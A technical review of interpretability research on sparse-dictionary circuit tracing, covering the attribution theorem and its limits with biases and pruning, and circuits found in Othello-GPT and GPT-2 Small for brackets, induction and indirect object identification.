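In the full graph of the example, the leaf scores 5, 4 and −3 sum to 6, the target's activation. The intermediate scores of 5 and 1 also sum to 6, because they describe the same influence at a later stage. Adding up all five scores would count everything twice. Ge and colleagues prove that the leaf scores always sum to the target:

$$a_t = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{leaves}} \mathrm{attr}_v .$$

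Their proof replaces each activation by the weighted sum of its inputs until only leaves remain. A slightly more explicit version starts from the fact that every node in the graph is active, so ReLU changes nothing and $a_u = \sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, a_v$. Multiplying both sides by $u$'s gradient and summing over all nodes that aren't leaves gives

$$\sum_{u \,\notin\, \text{leaves}} g_u a_u = \sum_{u \,\notin\, \text{leaves}} \; \sum_{v \to u} g_u\, k_{v,u}\, a_v = \sum_{v \neq t} a_v \sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, g_u = \sum_{v \neq t} g_v a_v .$$

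The second step groups the same terms by where each edge starts instead of where it ends, and the last step applies the rule for computing gradients. The left side contains the scores of the target and all intermediate nodes, and the right side contains the scores of all intermediate nodes and all leaves. The intermediate scores cancel, so the target's score equals the sum of the leaves' scores. Since the target's gradient is 1, its score is $a_t$.

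The result predates sparse dictionaries. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the output of a ReLU network without biases equals its input times its gradient. They note that multiplying all inputs of such a network by $1 + \epsilon$ also multiplies the output by $1 + \epsilon$, which changes the output by $\epsilon f(x)$. For small $\epsilon$, the gradient gives this change as $\epsilon\, x \cdot \nabla f(x)$, so $f(x) = x \cdot \nabla f(x)$. The feature graph is such a network, with the leaves as its inputs.

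Ge and colleagues judge their circuits by adding up the scores of the leaves that remain after pruning and comparing the sum with the target's original activation. This takes no extra run of the model, but the reliability of the comparison depends on the biases and the ReLU gates.

### Biases have to count as leaves

Ge and colleagues' equation for a node leaves out the encoder bias, and GPT-2's attention layers add their own biases. The feature in the earlier example has contributions of 3, 1 and 1 and a bias of −3.5, so its contributions sum to 5, more than three times its activation of 1.5.

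The solution is to treat each bias as another leaf. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the sum is then exact again:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b .$$

Here $b$ lists all the biases in the network. Ge and colleagues define two types of leaf, and neither includes biases, so their theorem as stated holds only for a graph without biases. However, their appendix on direct contributions describes a bias as contributing its own value to a layer's output.

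Activation functions other than ReLU need an extra term. Srinivas and Fleuret treat what the slope doesn't account for as an "implicit bias". In the GELU example from the Othello-GPT approximation, this is the gap between 0.43 and 0.35. Skip SAEs use ReLU, which leaves no such gap, so replacing the MLPs with them also simplifies the sum.

The bias in a single linear layer adds a constant to the output, but in a deeper network each bias reaches the output through whichever gates are open, so the total effect of the biases changes with the input. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes how to compute this total for one input by freezing the gates in the state that input produces, then passing zeros through the network. In a numerical check, the input and bias terms summed to the network's output to within about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

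Mazur and colleagues subtract a constant of this kind from the target before attributing the rest. They also use the target's value before ReLU, to explain why a feature is off as well as why it is on. Their attributions then sum exactly to what remains, and any gap after pruning is the amount that pruning removed. With their default settings, pruning cuts the number of edges about tenfold and raises the average relative error by about 4 percentage points.

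Counting biases makes the sum correct, but it doesn't always help explain the target. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, all the credit goes to a constant. The function is a one-input version of the OR gate suspected in Othello-GPT, where a constant also gets all the credit.

The signed threshold makes this problem worse. If the bias of −3.5 in the example above were a leaf, its score would be negative, so hierarchical attribution would drop it like any other inhibitor, and the remaining contributions would still sum to 5.

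### Gates that stay open

The proof also assumes that ReLU leaves every node unchanged. This is true in the original run, where every node in the graph was active, but may not be once some nodes are removed.

Suppose the leaves are $y_1 = y_2 = y_3 = 1$ and $v = 1$, and the rest of the graph is

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3 - v) = 2, \qquad w = 3v = 3, \qquad t = u + w = 5 .$$

The scores are 2 for $u$, 3 for $w$ and 1 for each $y$. The leaf $v$ contributes 3 through $w$ and −1 through $u$, so its score is 2. The leaf scores sum to 5, as the theorem requires.

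At a threshold of 1.5, both pruning methods keep $u$, $w$ and $v$ and drop the three $y$ leaves. The only remaining leaf is $v$, so the leaf sum is 2, which is 40% of the original activation. Recomputing the pruned graph from $v$ gives $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ and leaves $w$ at 3, so the target is 3, or 60% of the original activation.

The two disagree because the backward pass leaves $u$'s gate open, as it was in the original run. $u$ therefore passes on −1 from $v$, but a real ReLU feature can never have a negative activation. Ge and colleagues state the theorem for any subgraph, and their proof uses the equation for a node without its ReLU. For a pruned graph, the leaf sum is therefore the value the target would have if all the kept features stayed linear, even below zero. It matches a rerun as long as every kept feature still has a positive total input, as in the first graph at a threshold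 of 0.5, where a rerun also gives 9.

Ge and colleagues describe the leaf sum as the causal effect of the circuit and point out that it is immune to backup behaviour. It is immune only because no feature can respond to the removals, including features that the removals would switch off. Rerunning the pruned graph with the attention patterns still fixed would take little compute and would show whether any features switch off. Backup behaviour wouldn't interfere with that rerun, since the components that might compensate are either absent or unable to change where they attend. Ablating the same features in GPT-2 itself could give a different result again, because features that were off might turn on and heads might attend to other tokens.

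Hierarchical attribution ensures that every kept node still leads to the target, but the circuit may not show where that node's activation came from. In the second graph, for example, a threshold of 1.5 keeps $u$ because its score is 2, but the three leaves that activated it are all pruned.

This can also distort the leaf sum, because Ge and colleagues define a leaf as a node with no incoming edges. Suppose $v$ didn't feed $u$, so that $u$ is 3 and the target is 6. At a threshold of 1.5, $u$ again loses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, which now leaves it with no incoming edges. Under the definition, $u$ is a leaf of the pruned graph with a score of 3, and the leaf sum is 6, or 100% of the target. If only the original leaves count, the sum is 3, or 50%. The first figure would make the circuit look complete even though half of the target is unexplained.

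At a threshold of 2.5, however, hierarchical attribution works better than the standard method on the original version of this graph. It drops $u$, which removes $v$'s negative path, so $v$'s score rises from 2 to 3 and $v$ stays in the circuit along with $w$. The leaf sum is 3, and rerunning the circuit also gives 3. The standard method keeps $w$ but drops $v$, because $v$'s full score still includes the −1 from its path through $u$. Discarding disconnected nodes afterward wouldn't bring $v$ back.

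### The test on 20 prompts

Ge and colleagues report only one comparison of the two pruning methods, using 20 prompts for indirect object identification, the task of choosing between two names. They pruned the graphs at 30 thresholds and plotted logit recovery, the share of the target logit that the remaining graph accounts for, against the number of remaining nodes. Hierarchical attribution recovered more of the logit than the standard method throughout.

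One would expect this if standard pruning leaves many disconnected nodes, which enlarge the circuit without contributing anything. The result supports using hierarchical attribution over plain one-pass pruning, which takes about as much computation. It doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if the standard method also discarded disconnected nodes, a simple step that Ge and colleagues didn't include in the comparison.

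Logit recovery is also an imperfect measure of a circuit. Since the threshold removes inhibitors, recovery can exceed 100%, and above that, a higher figure means a worse match. Even below 100%, a pruned graph may score well partly because it lacks the features that lower the logit. The task is to tell two names apart, but if the target is only the correct name's logit, a circuit that raises both names' logits equally would score as well as one that distinguishes them.

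The test compares two ways of pruning with the same score, so it can't show whether the score itself identifies the right features. Checking that would require ablating the features in GPT-2 and comparing the effects, or running the pruned graph on its own to see whether it still ranks the right name higher. The test also doesn't cover what determines where attention heads attend, which matters a great deal in this task and which Ge and colleagues trace separately. It uses only 20 prompts from one task in one small model, so the results may not hold for longer texts, where each feature's influence might be spread over many more paths and a fixed threshold could remove more of it.

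## Circuits found in Othello-GPT

Othello suits a first test of patch-free tracing because the board shows what the model ought to represent after every move. Researchers can therefore check a feature's supposed meaning against the game, which is rarely possible with text. He et al. treat Othello as preparation for studying language models.

### The game and the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a board of 64 squares. The four centre squares start occupied. When a new disc and another of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, in any of eight directions, the enclosed discs flip to that colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc.

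Othello-GPT never receives the board, the rules or the colour of each move, only the squares played so far, and it learns no strategy.

Kenneth Li and colleagues, who introduced the model in 2023, looked for a representation of the board using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Nonlinear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained model, but linear probes did little better than chance. Nanda then found, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, that linear probes also work if the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty". This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players, so a model that represents ownership relative to the player whose turn it is needs to learn them only once.

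Nanda also showed that editing the residual stream along the probes' directions changes which moves the model predicts as legal, so the model uses this information. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a linear probe on an 8-layer version of the model classified 99.4% of squares correctly over 58,000 positions. A sparse dictionary should find linear directions like the one for "this square is mine" without labels.

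He and colleagues trained a smaller version of Othello-GPT, with 6 layers instead of 8 and a width of 128, on about a billion sequences. Its accuracy is 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for the original.

### Dictionaries that are barely sparse

Only about 256 features in each dictionary activated on any of 50,000 inputs, so the nearly 128 active at once in the late MLPs are about half of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes that discussed the paper a month after its release, reports an average of about 60 to 100 active features per token, depending on the dictionary.

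The near-perfect reconstruction does not by itself show that the directions mean anything, because a suitable set of directions can rebuild any list of 128 numbers exactly with at most 128 of those directions active.

The labels are also less certain. He and colleagues labeled each feature by taking the 2,048 board states that activated it most, out of 1.2 million, and plotting what those states had in common. If 60 to 100 of 256 features are active at a time, the average feature is active on some 280,000 to 470,000 states, so its label is based on less than 1% of the states that activate it. Anthropic warns that features in such dense dictionaries tend to have several unrelated meanings at lower activations. Its researchers wanted to see tests of how specific the features are. They also wanted sparser dictionaries, which might give clearer circuits that explain more of the effects of ablations.

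Part of the density may come from the game. A late position has dozens of occupied squares, so even an ideal dictionary with one feature per disc would have dozens active at once. He et al. find that more features activate as the board fills up. They also think they set the sparsity penalty too low.

### What the features represent

The kinds of features change with depth. Below, L2A474 means feature 474 in the dictionary for layer 2's attention output, and an M in place of the A marks an MLP. Layer numbering starts at 0.

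| Location | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, attention and MLP | The square of the current move, sometimes with the direction of a flip | L0M996: move at a-4, flipping the disc above |
| Layer 1 attention to layer 4 MLP | Who owns a square | L1M158: e-2 is mine |
| Layer 5 attention | Which squares are empty | L5A336: c-3 is empty |
| Layer 5 MLP | Which moves are legal | L5M733: b-3 is legal |

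The boundaries aren't strict, since features for the current move also appear in the MLPs of layers 1 to 3. The features for legal moves contribute directly to the logits of those moves. He et al. conclude that their dictionaries contain every type of feature that earlier probing had found, although they may not contain one for every square.

The paper's square labels are inconsistent. The text numbers columns from 1 to 8, the board diagram numbers them from 0 to 7, and a later figure shifts one circuit's squares one column to the left. The labels below follow the board diagram, with rows lettered a to h from the bottom. The mix-up carried over into Anthropic's summary, which places the three discs of one flip on d-2, c-2 and b-4. The middle disc should be on c-3, because the three must be in a line.

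### Assembling a local board from three moves

For the first circuit, He and colleagues picked a random game and traced L2A474, the most active feature in layer 2's attention output at move 8. White has just played b-4, which encloses the black disc on c-3 between b-4 and d-2 and flips it. At this token, "mine" means white. L2A474 represents the owners of six nearby squares, and its three largest contributors cover all six:

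| Source token | Contributor | Meaning at its own token | Meaning at move 8 | Main head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6 (white) | L1M179 | d-2 is mine | d-2 is mine | 5 |
| Move 7 (black) | L1M755 | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are mine | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are theirs | 2 |
| Move 8 (white) | L1M379 | c-3 and d-4 are mine | c-3 and d-4 are mine | 5 |

The second row shows why the model needs more than one head for this. At move 7, "mine" means black, so the same three discs have to change from "mine" to "theirs" on the way to move 8. Discs from move 6 have to stay "mine". A head applies one fixed OV matrix to every token it reads, so it can't preserve ownership for some moves and reverse it for others. Using separate heads for the player's own moves and the opponent's solves this problem. He and colleagues infer from the attention patterns that head 5 attends to the player's own moves and head 2 to the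 opponent's.

The main head accounts for 105% to 113% of what each contributor adds through the whole attention layer. The figures exceed 100% because the other heads' contributions are close to zero and slightly negative overall. So each piece of information travels through a single head here, with no sign of attention superposition.

The circuit also suggests how the model tracks the board without replaying the game. Anthropic points out that a transformer with $L$ layers can do only about $2L$ calculations in sequence. This model can do about 12, but a game can last 60 moves, so the model can't update the board one move at a time. In this example, layer 1 works out parts of the board at moves 6, 7 and 8 in parallel, and layer 2 combines them.

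However, the three contributors account for only a small proportion of L2A474's activation. He et al. say that most of the other contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning, because the features are redundant, but they give no figures. Even if they are right, the three contributors only illustrate the types of information involved.

Combining older boards can also bring in outdated information. Before move 8, c-3 was black, so a copy of the board from move 7 could wrongly mark it as "theirs" unless the newer information outweighs it. He et al. speculate that the newer information sometimes fails to do so, which causes wrong predictions, but they left the question for later work.

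### How a head finds the opponent's moves

The trace through layer 2 takes its attention patterns as given, but He and colleagues did study a similar head, head 0 in layer 1, which attends to the opponent's moves in most games. They split one of its attention scores, for a black move attending to the white move just before it, into contributions from pairs of features.

The strongest pairs combine an indicator of black at the attending token with an indicator of white at the attended token. The black indicators are the position embedding and L0A195. The white indicators are the position embedding and the white-move features L0M847 and L0A659.

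The players normally alternate, so whether a move's position in the sequence is odd or even shows its colour. This stops working after a player with no legal move has to pass, because none of the model's 60 tokens represents a pass. The colour features might help in such cases, but the example doesn't test that.

The result plausibly explains why this score is high, but not why the head attends more to the opponent's moves than to the player's own. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't explain the relative strength of scores.

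### Detecting a flipped disc

L1M379, one of the three contributors to L2A474, already represents c-3 as white at move 8, when the disc has just flipped. To recognise the flip, the model has to combine information about at least three squares: the new disc on b-4, the black disc on c-3 and the white disc on d-2.

He and colleagues traced L1M379 with Approximate Direct Contribution, their fixed-gate approximation for MLPs. The three largest contributors are features of layer 0's attention output, corresponding to moves 6, 7 and 8, which placed three discs in a line. The attention heads seem to add information about whether each disc belongs to the player or the opponent. The MLP then combines the three features like an AND gate. If the line is white, black, white, the middle disc has flipped.

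Heads 6 and 7 both contribute to one of the three features, L0A629, while the other two depend on head 7 alone. He et al. consider this an example of attention superposition in an ordinary trained model.

Their evidence for the AND gate is weaker than the clean diagram suggests. Consider two ways of combining inputs that are each 0 or 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c) .$$

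The function on the left is an AND gate, since its output is zero unless all three inputs are on. The function on the right adds the inputs. When all three are on, the approximation gives each input a contribution of 1 in both functions, and only the bias differs, so a list of top contributors isn't enough to distinguish them. Removing one input at a time would reveal the difference, because the left-hand output would drop to zero, while the right-hand output would drop only from 3 to 2. He et al. report no such test for L1M379, and their general comparison with ablation checked only which contributors ranked highest.

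It's also unclear how strict the condition is. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study by another researcher, describes a similar rule that applies across all games. If A4 is played and B4 and C4 are not blank, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is also an AND of three conditions, but two of them require only that a square is occupied, whoever owns it. Such a rule would often be wrong by itself, and the case study suggests that the model adds up many similar rules. A single example where the line is white, black, white can't show whether L1M379 depends on the colours or on a looser condition that tends to be right.

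The same is true of the other two circuits. He and colleagues say that they analysed particular inputs, chose cases with clean structures and don't claim a general understanding of the model. They didn't ablate any of the three circuits to see whether the model's predictions change. But their account is consistent across two steps, since the flip that layer 1 detects is one of the pieces that layer 2 assembles.

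### Later work on a smaller board

An independent researcher later applied similar tools to a model of Othello on a 6-by-6 board and posted the results on an online forum. The model has 3 layers, width 128 and about 600,000 parameters, and its top prediction is legal 99.3% of the time. The researcher trained SAEs for the attention layers and transcoders for the MLPs. The researcher also trained transcoders for the LayerNorms so that no step needed a frozen scale. Each dictionary recovered at least 94% of the loss.

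The graph in this study comes from the weights alone. For example, the strength of an edge into an MLP feature is the dot product of that feature's encoder row and the upstream feature's direction, both scaled to length 1. This method takes little compute and needs no choice of input, but it shows only which features could influence each other, not whether they ever do so strongly in a game.

The researcher traced the logit for the corner square A1 by following the strongest positive and negative edges. One branch leads to a feature representing a line where A1 is empty, A2 is "theirs" and A3 is "mine", where "mine" means the player about to move. A second feature represents the same pattern along A1, B1 and C1. A later feature combines the two and activates whenever A1 is legal, while features for an occupied A1 lower the logit. This is the same enclosed-line pattern that He and colleagues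 found in their flip circuit, but here the model uses it to compute whether a move is legal.

A less expected finding was a feature in the last MLP that activates mostly when A1 is legal but lowers A1's logit. It is inactive only when the model predicts the last move of the game. The researcher suspects it evens out the predictions when many moves are legal, and found similar features for other squares. Hierarchical attribution would remove such a feature from the circuit because its threshold is positive. As with the original circuits, the researcher left activation patching tests for later.

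*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, provides much of the missing causal evidence about features, but not about circuits. The 6-by-6 model has 6 layers and width 128, like the original OpenMOSS model, and reaches 99.62% accuracy. A linear probe identifies "mine", "theirs" and "empty" with 98.0% accuracy, versus 75.5% for black, white and empty, so the relative encoding appears here too.

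Zhang trained transcoders on the MLPs and SAEs on the residual stream, each with 8,192 features. To score the features, Zhang fitted decision trees that use about 700 simple facts about the game to predict when each feature is active. A tree that predicts perfectly has an F1 score of 1. The table gives the share of features with F1 scores above two cut-offs.

| Layer | Active transcoder features per token | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 | SAE, F1 above 0.99 |
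|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 58.1% | 85% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 10.3 | 16.7% | 76% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 10.4% | 68% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 19.2 | 4.9% | 49% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 29.9 | 4.1% | 58% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 227.9 | 1.8% | 71% | 6.8% |

Up to layer 4, these dictionaries are far sparser than those of He and colleagues, partly because the board is smaller. Many early features are as simple as hoped, such as one that is active until someone plays a particular square. Squares outside the centre start empty, so this is effectively an "empty" feature in layer 0, much earlier than the layer 5 examples in the original paper.

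The steep decline in later layers seems to count against the original picture of tidy "legal move" features at the end of the model, though the test may underrate these features. Zhang's list of facts, as the thesis describes it, covers how many moves are legal and where they tend to be, but not whether a given square is legal. A tree would need many branches to determine this from the board. Zhang does find that most of the layer 5 features above 0.90 need trees too deep for anyone to really follow.

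Zhang trained the dictionaries to be sparse and preserve the model's predictions, but did not require them to match the original activations. Accuracy stays between 99.3% and 99.6% with one dictionary in place. Zhang concludes that any remaining uninterpretable features reflect the model's own representations, but this training also allows a dictionary to reach the same predictions through a different computation.

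The interventions are the strongest part of the thesis. Zhang swapped the activations of two layer 0 features so that they indicated a move at square 18 instead of 32. The probability of a move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, and the probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%.

Changing the model's representation of the board was harder. Zeroing nine layer 4 features for an opponent's disc on one square raised the probability of a move that is legal only without that disc from 0.02% to 7.4%. But the probability of moves that require the disc fell only slightly, from 25.7% to 21.8%. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. The model evidently also stores the information outside these features, which fits the redundancy that He and colleagues reported. All six interventions in the thesis use the same game, so they show that such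 features can matter but not how often they do.

Zhang didn't trace circuits, arguing that this requires interpretable features at every depth. Most of the uninterpretable transcoder features in layer 4 seem to compute the directions and positions of flips. The OpenMOSS flip circuit covers the easiest case, a single disc enclosed by three consecutive moves early in the game. A move on a full-size board can flip up to six discs in one line, and can flip discs in several lines at once. Neither later study has traced how a model computes these larger flips.

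## Circuits found in GPT-2 Small

Ge and colleagues traced three behaviours in GPT-2 Small. Two of them, induction and indirect object identification, already had explanations in terms of attention heads. Those explanations give researchers something to compare the features with, since text, unlike Othello, has no board for checking what a feature means. The third behaviour, keeping track of brackets, is the simplest and needs only two layers.

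### Inside the brackets

One feature in layer 1's attention dictionary is active on tokens inside square brackets, and another is active on tokens inside round brackets. Both activate more strongly as the nesting gets deeper. Ge and colleagues compare this to a finite state automaton (a machine that switches between a fixed set of states as it reads), with each depth of nesting as a state.

The square-bracket feature was traced by hand on the template "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". Its main contributor is a feature in layer 0's skip SAE that responds to an opening bracket. The table gives that feature's share of the activation at three tokens, and the last column gives the remainder, which comes from all other contributors.

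| Token | Brackets so far | Depth | Share from opening brackets | Share from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | [ | 1 | 104.1% | −4.1% |
| "2" | [ [ | 2 | 102.6% | −2.6% |
| "3" | [ [ ] | 1 | 314.2% | −214.2% |

As in the Othello circuit, a share exceeds 100% when the other contributions are negative overall. If the opening brackets add 22 and everything else subtracts 15, the activation is 7 and the opening brackets' share is 22/7, or about 314%. The share jumps at "3" because the inner pair has just closed, and another feature in layer 0's skip SAE, which responds to "]", cancels much of what the opening brackets add. The jump doesn't mean that opening brackets matter three times as much.

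If the closing bracket accounts for all of the −214.2%, it subtracts about 1.4 times as much as each opening bracket adds on average. That would fit the paper's observation that nearer opening brackets contribute more. Tokens just after an opening bracket attend to it strongly, and the attention weakens as the text continues.

On average, 83.8% of the opening brackets' contribution passes through head 1 of layer 1, and the suppression passes through the same head. This head attends to brackets mainly because of a bias. Ge and colleagues write this bias as $b_O$, the usual symbol for an output bias, but they presumably mean the query bias, $b_Q$, because a head's output bias can't affect where that head attends.

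This mechanism can't count brackets exactly, as an automaton would, because a head's attention weights add up to one. If each opening bracket gets as much attention as all the ordinary tokens together, one bracket gets half of the attention and two get two thirds between them, so the feature becomes stronger with depth but doesn't double. The feature should also weaken towards the end of a long bracketed passage, as attention to the opening bracket fades, even though the depth hasn't changed.

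The one-step contributions are exact for this template, but Ge and colleagues didn't ablate either bracket feature, and an ablation could have a larger effect than the contribution suggests. Removing the "]" feature, for instance, would raise the square-bracket feature both by removing the "]" feature's negative contribution and by freeing some attention for the opening brackets.

### Copying the "M" in "WebM"

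Ge and colleagues studied induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, using the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", an attention feature activates and raises the logits of single capital letters, and the model predicts "M".

Most of this feature's activation comes from the first "M". One feature at that token, from layer 0's skip SAE, contributes 35.0%. The next seven, from layers 0, 1 and 3, contribute another 33.0% in total, and each represents either "M" or any single capital letter. Unlisted contributors account for the remaining third or so. Most of the contribution from the "M" features passes through head 1 of layer 5 (head 5.1).

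To explain why head 5.1 attends to the first "M", the paper splits the head's attention score into feature pairs. In the pairs that contribute most, a "Web" feature at the second "Web" matches a feature at "M" that represents "the previous token was Web". These "previous token" features come mainly from head 2.2, which attends to the previous token. The head can find that token because a group of layer 0 attention features carries information from the position embeddings.

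The result is a complete chain from positions to a prediction, and it agrees with the standard account of induction. However, the sentence repeats "in Web", not only "Web", which matters because Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 specialises in longer matches. On random repeated tokens, its average attention to the token that induction would copy rises from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once at least two tokens match. When they replaced the earlier of two matching tokens in real text with a random one, head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5, which needs only one matching token, still had an average of 0.43.

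So if someone changed one "in" in the WebM sentence, head 5.1 would probably stop attending to "M". The "Web" pairs can't explain this, since both occurrences of "Web" would remain. Either "in" acts through smaller terms in the score, or the "Web" features depend on the word before. The top pairs for one sentence don't show which is true, but changing one word and repeating the trace might.

### The known circuit for two names

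Indirect object identification is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". John, the repeated name, is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object. GPT-2 Small does this well. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reports an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the indirect object, which had a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of examples.

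They explained the behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which kept 87% of the logit difference when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. Its main route has four steps:

1. Previous token heads copy the subject's name to the token after its first mention.
2. At the second mention, induction heads use this record to find that token, and duplicate token heads find the first mention directly. Their outputs mark the name as a repeat and indicate where it first appeared.
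3. At the last token, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) copy this signal and use it to steer the next heads away from the subject.
4. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The signal in step 3 has two parts, one for the subject's name and one for its position. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered prompts. Randomising the name part lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position part lowered it to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. Position therefore matters more, but they couldn't work out how the model represents it. Their best guess was the distance between the two mentions of the subject.

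Ge and colleagues used hierarchical attribution to trace the logit for two versions of the prompt and then explained the attention scores of the main heads. They sorted the features into four groups and matched each group to a class of heads:

| Feature group, Ge and colleagues | Their heads | Class, Wang and colleagues | Known heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 |
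| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | 5.5, 6.9 |
| Association | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9 | Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

The researchers call the agreement strong. Seven of their ten heads are in the expected class, and 4.1 may be a typo for 4.11. That is a good result for a method that never edits the model, though they already knew the answer when they chose which heads to examine. Two known heads that lower the correct name's logit, 10.7 and 11.10, are missing from their list. Hierarchical attribution drops inhibitors, so this isn't evidence that the two heads are inactive.

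### Swapping the first two names

The prompts "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" have the same answer, "Mary". Ge and colleagues' new claim is that the same heads are at work on both prompts, but the features passing through them depend on whether the answer comes after the word "and".

In the version that starts with John, the model at "Mary" combines features for "Mary" and for "the previous token was and" into what the paper calls a consecutive entity feature, which marks the second name in an "A and B" pattern. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the token after the first "John", which is "and". The resulting feature represents "an 'and' came after John earlier". It also raises the logit of "and" as the next word, although the correct next word is "gave".

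At the final "to", another feature indicates that a person or thing is likely to come next. The association features at "to" receive the information about "and" from the second "John". In the name mover heads, these association features match the consecutive entity feature at "Mary", so the heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

This can't work when the sentence starts with Mary, because the name after "and" is then John. Instead, "Mary" activates a centred entity feature, which marks the first mention of a name or object that seems important. At "went", the word after the first "John", a feature represents that an "A and B" pattern has just occurred. An induction head copies this information to the second "John", and from there it is passed to "to". The association features at "to" now match centred entities, so the name mover heads attend to "Mary". Ge and colleagues add that the repeated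 "John" suppresses the association feature for consecutive entities.

The two routes are asymmetric because GPT-2's tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. The model processes "Mary" at the start of the sentence before it has any information about the "and" that follows. The centred entity feature therefore can't represent "the name before and", and it would also mark any other important name. Ge and colleagues accept this and argue that such a name could also be a correct answer, as "Anna" could be after "When Anna met Mary and John at the store, John gave the bag to".

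The paper describes the two circuits as made of "completely different" features, but its appendix contradicts this. The appendix lists the features for the individual words, for "the previous token was John" and for an upcoming entity as playing the same role in both prompts. The circuits differ in the features that mark Mary and those that determine which name the last token attends to.

The distinction between the two orders was also less new than they suggest when they write that existing work doesn't make it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described the main S-inhibition signal as "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name", depending on where the subject appears. Such a signal has to differ between the orders, so the new part is the role of "and".

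Their evidence for that role is weak. They call their interpretation "non-rigorous", it covers two prompts, and they didn't change any feature to test the prediction. The pruned graph also can't show that the consecutive entity route is suppressed, because it excludes inactive features and those with negative scores. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the analysis is specific to certain inputs and might not generalise. Their pruning test on 20 prompts doesn't help, because it didn't check what the features mean.

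### Testing the role of "and"

Kissane and colleagues reached almost the same conclusion at about the same time with separately trained dictionaries. They did test it, by ablating layer 5's attention features one at a time at the second mention of the subject. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated.

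All three features respond to repeated tokens. Two matter when the subject first appeared before "and", and the third matters when it first appeared after "and". These features correspond well to the induction features that Ge and colleagues found at the second "John". Layers 3 and 6 have similar features.

This suggested that the position signal depends only on whether the subject's first mention came before or after "and". To check this without a dictionary, Kissane and colleagues ran the model on altered prompts, took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the subject, and patched them into the original run. They measured how much of the logit difference remained, on a scale where 100% is the intact model and 0% is the model with those outputs set to zero.

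In the first test, they kept the subject's position relative to "and" but changed almost everything else, replacing the names and adding filler text at the start and between the two mentions of the subject. Even so, 93% of the logit difference survived, which rules out the distance between the mentions as the main signal, at least for these two layers. In the second test, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and just 43% survived. If the signal were simply whether the subject was the first or second name, this change should have made little difference.

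They repeated the second test with five other replacements. The share that survived ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus", and was 35% for a comma.

This is strong causal evidence that "and" matters, and much better than anything in the OpenMOSS paper. It doesn't quite show that "and" is the whole signal, because more than a quarter of the logit difference remained with every replacement. The model may treat some of these words as a weaker "and", which would explain why "plus" did best, or it may also use the order of the names. The scale also makes the remainder harder to interpret, since outputs with no information about position might still do better than outputs of zero.

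Kissane and colleagues also traced how the features affect attention. They followed the path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover head 9.9, and split the last token's attention score for the second name in the sentence into terms. Over 100 prompts, eight feature pairs explained 62% of the variation in these terms, while terms with a reconstruction error explained about 15%. The pairs raise attention to the name after "and" when it is the answer and lower it when it is the subject. So an S-inhibition head sometimes directs attention towards the answer instead of away from the subject.

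For prompts where the answer follows "and", this matches the account of Ge and colleagues. When the answer comes before "and", the two accounts differ in emphasis. In Ge and colleagues' account, the last token attends to "Mary" as a centred entity, while in Kissane and colleagues' account, it attends less to "John" as the name after "and". Both could be true, since lowering the score for "John" also raises the attention weight on "Mary". But Kissane and colleagues analysed only the score for the second name, which is "John" in this order, so their result doesn't show whether the centred entity feature is needed.

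They didn't attempt a full feature circuit for the task because their dictionaries weren't good enough. Replacing attention outputs with reconstructions in any one of layers 1 to 6 left the logit difference about the same. The difference dropped noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8, and rose in the last three layers, where the model's other predictions also changed a lot. They suspect late layers need many rare features for particular names, which seldom come up in dictionary training.

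The association and name mover features of Ge and colleagues are in those late layers. Their dictionaries have five or six times as many active features per token in layers 7 to 9, which may be enough to avoid the problem, but the paper doesn't report a similar layer-by-layer check on this task. The evidence is therefore stronger for the early part of their circuit than for the late part.

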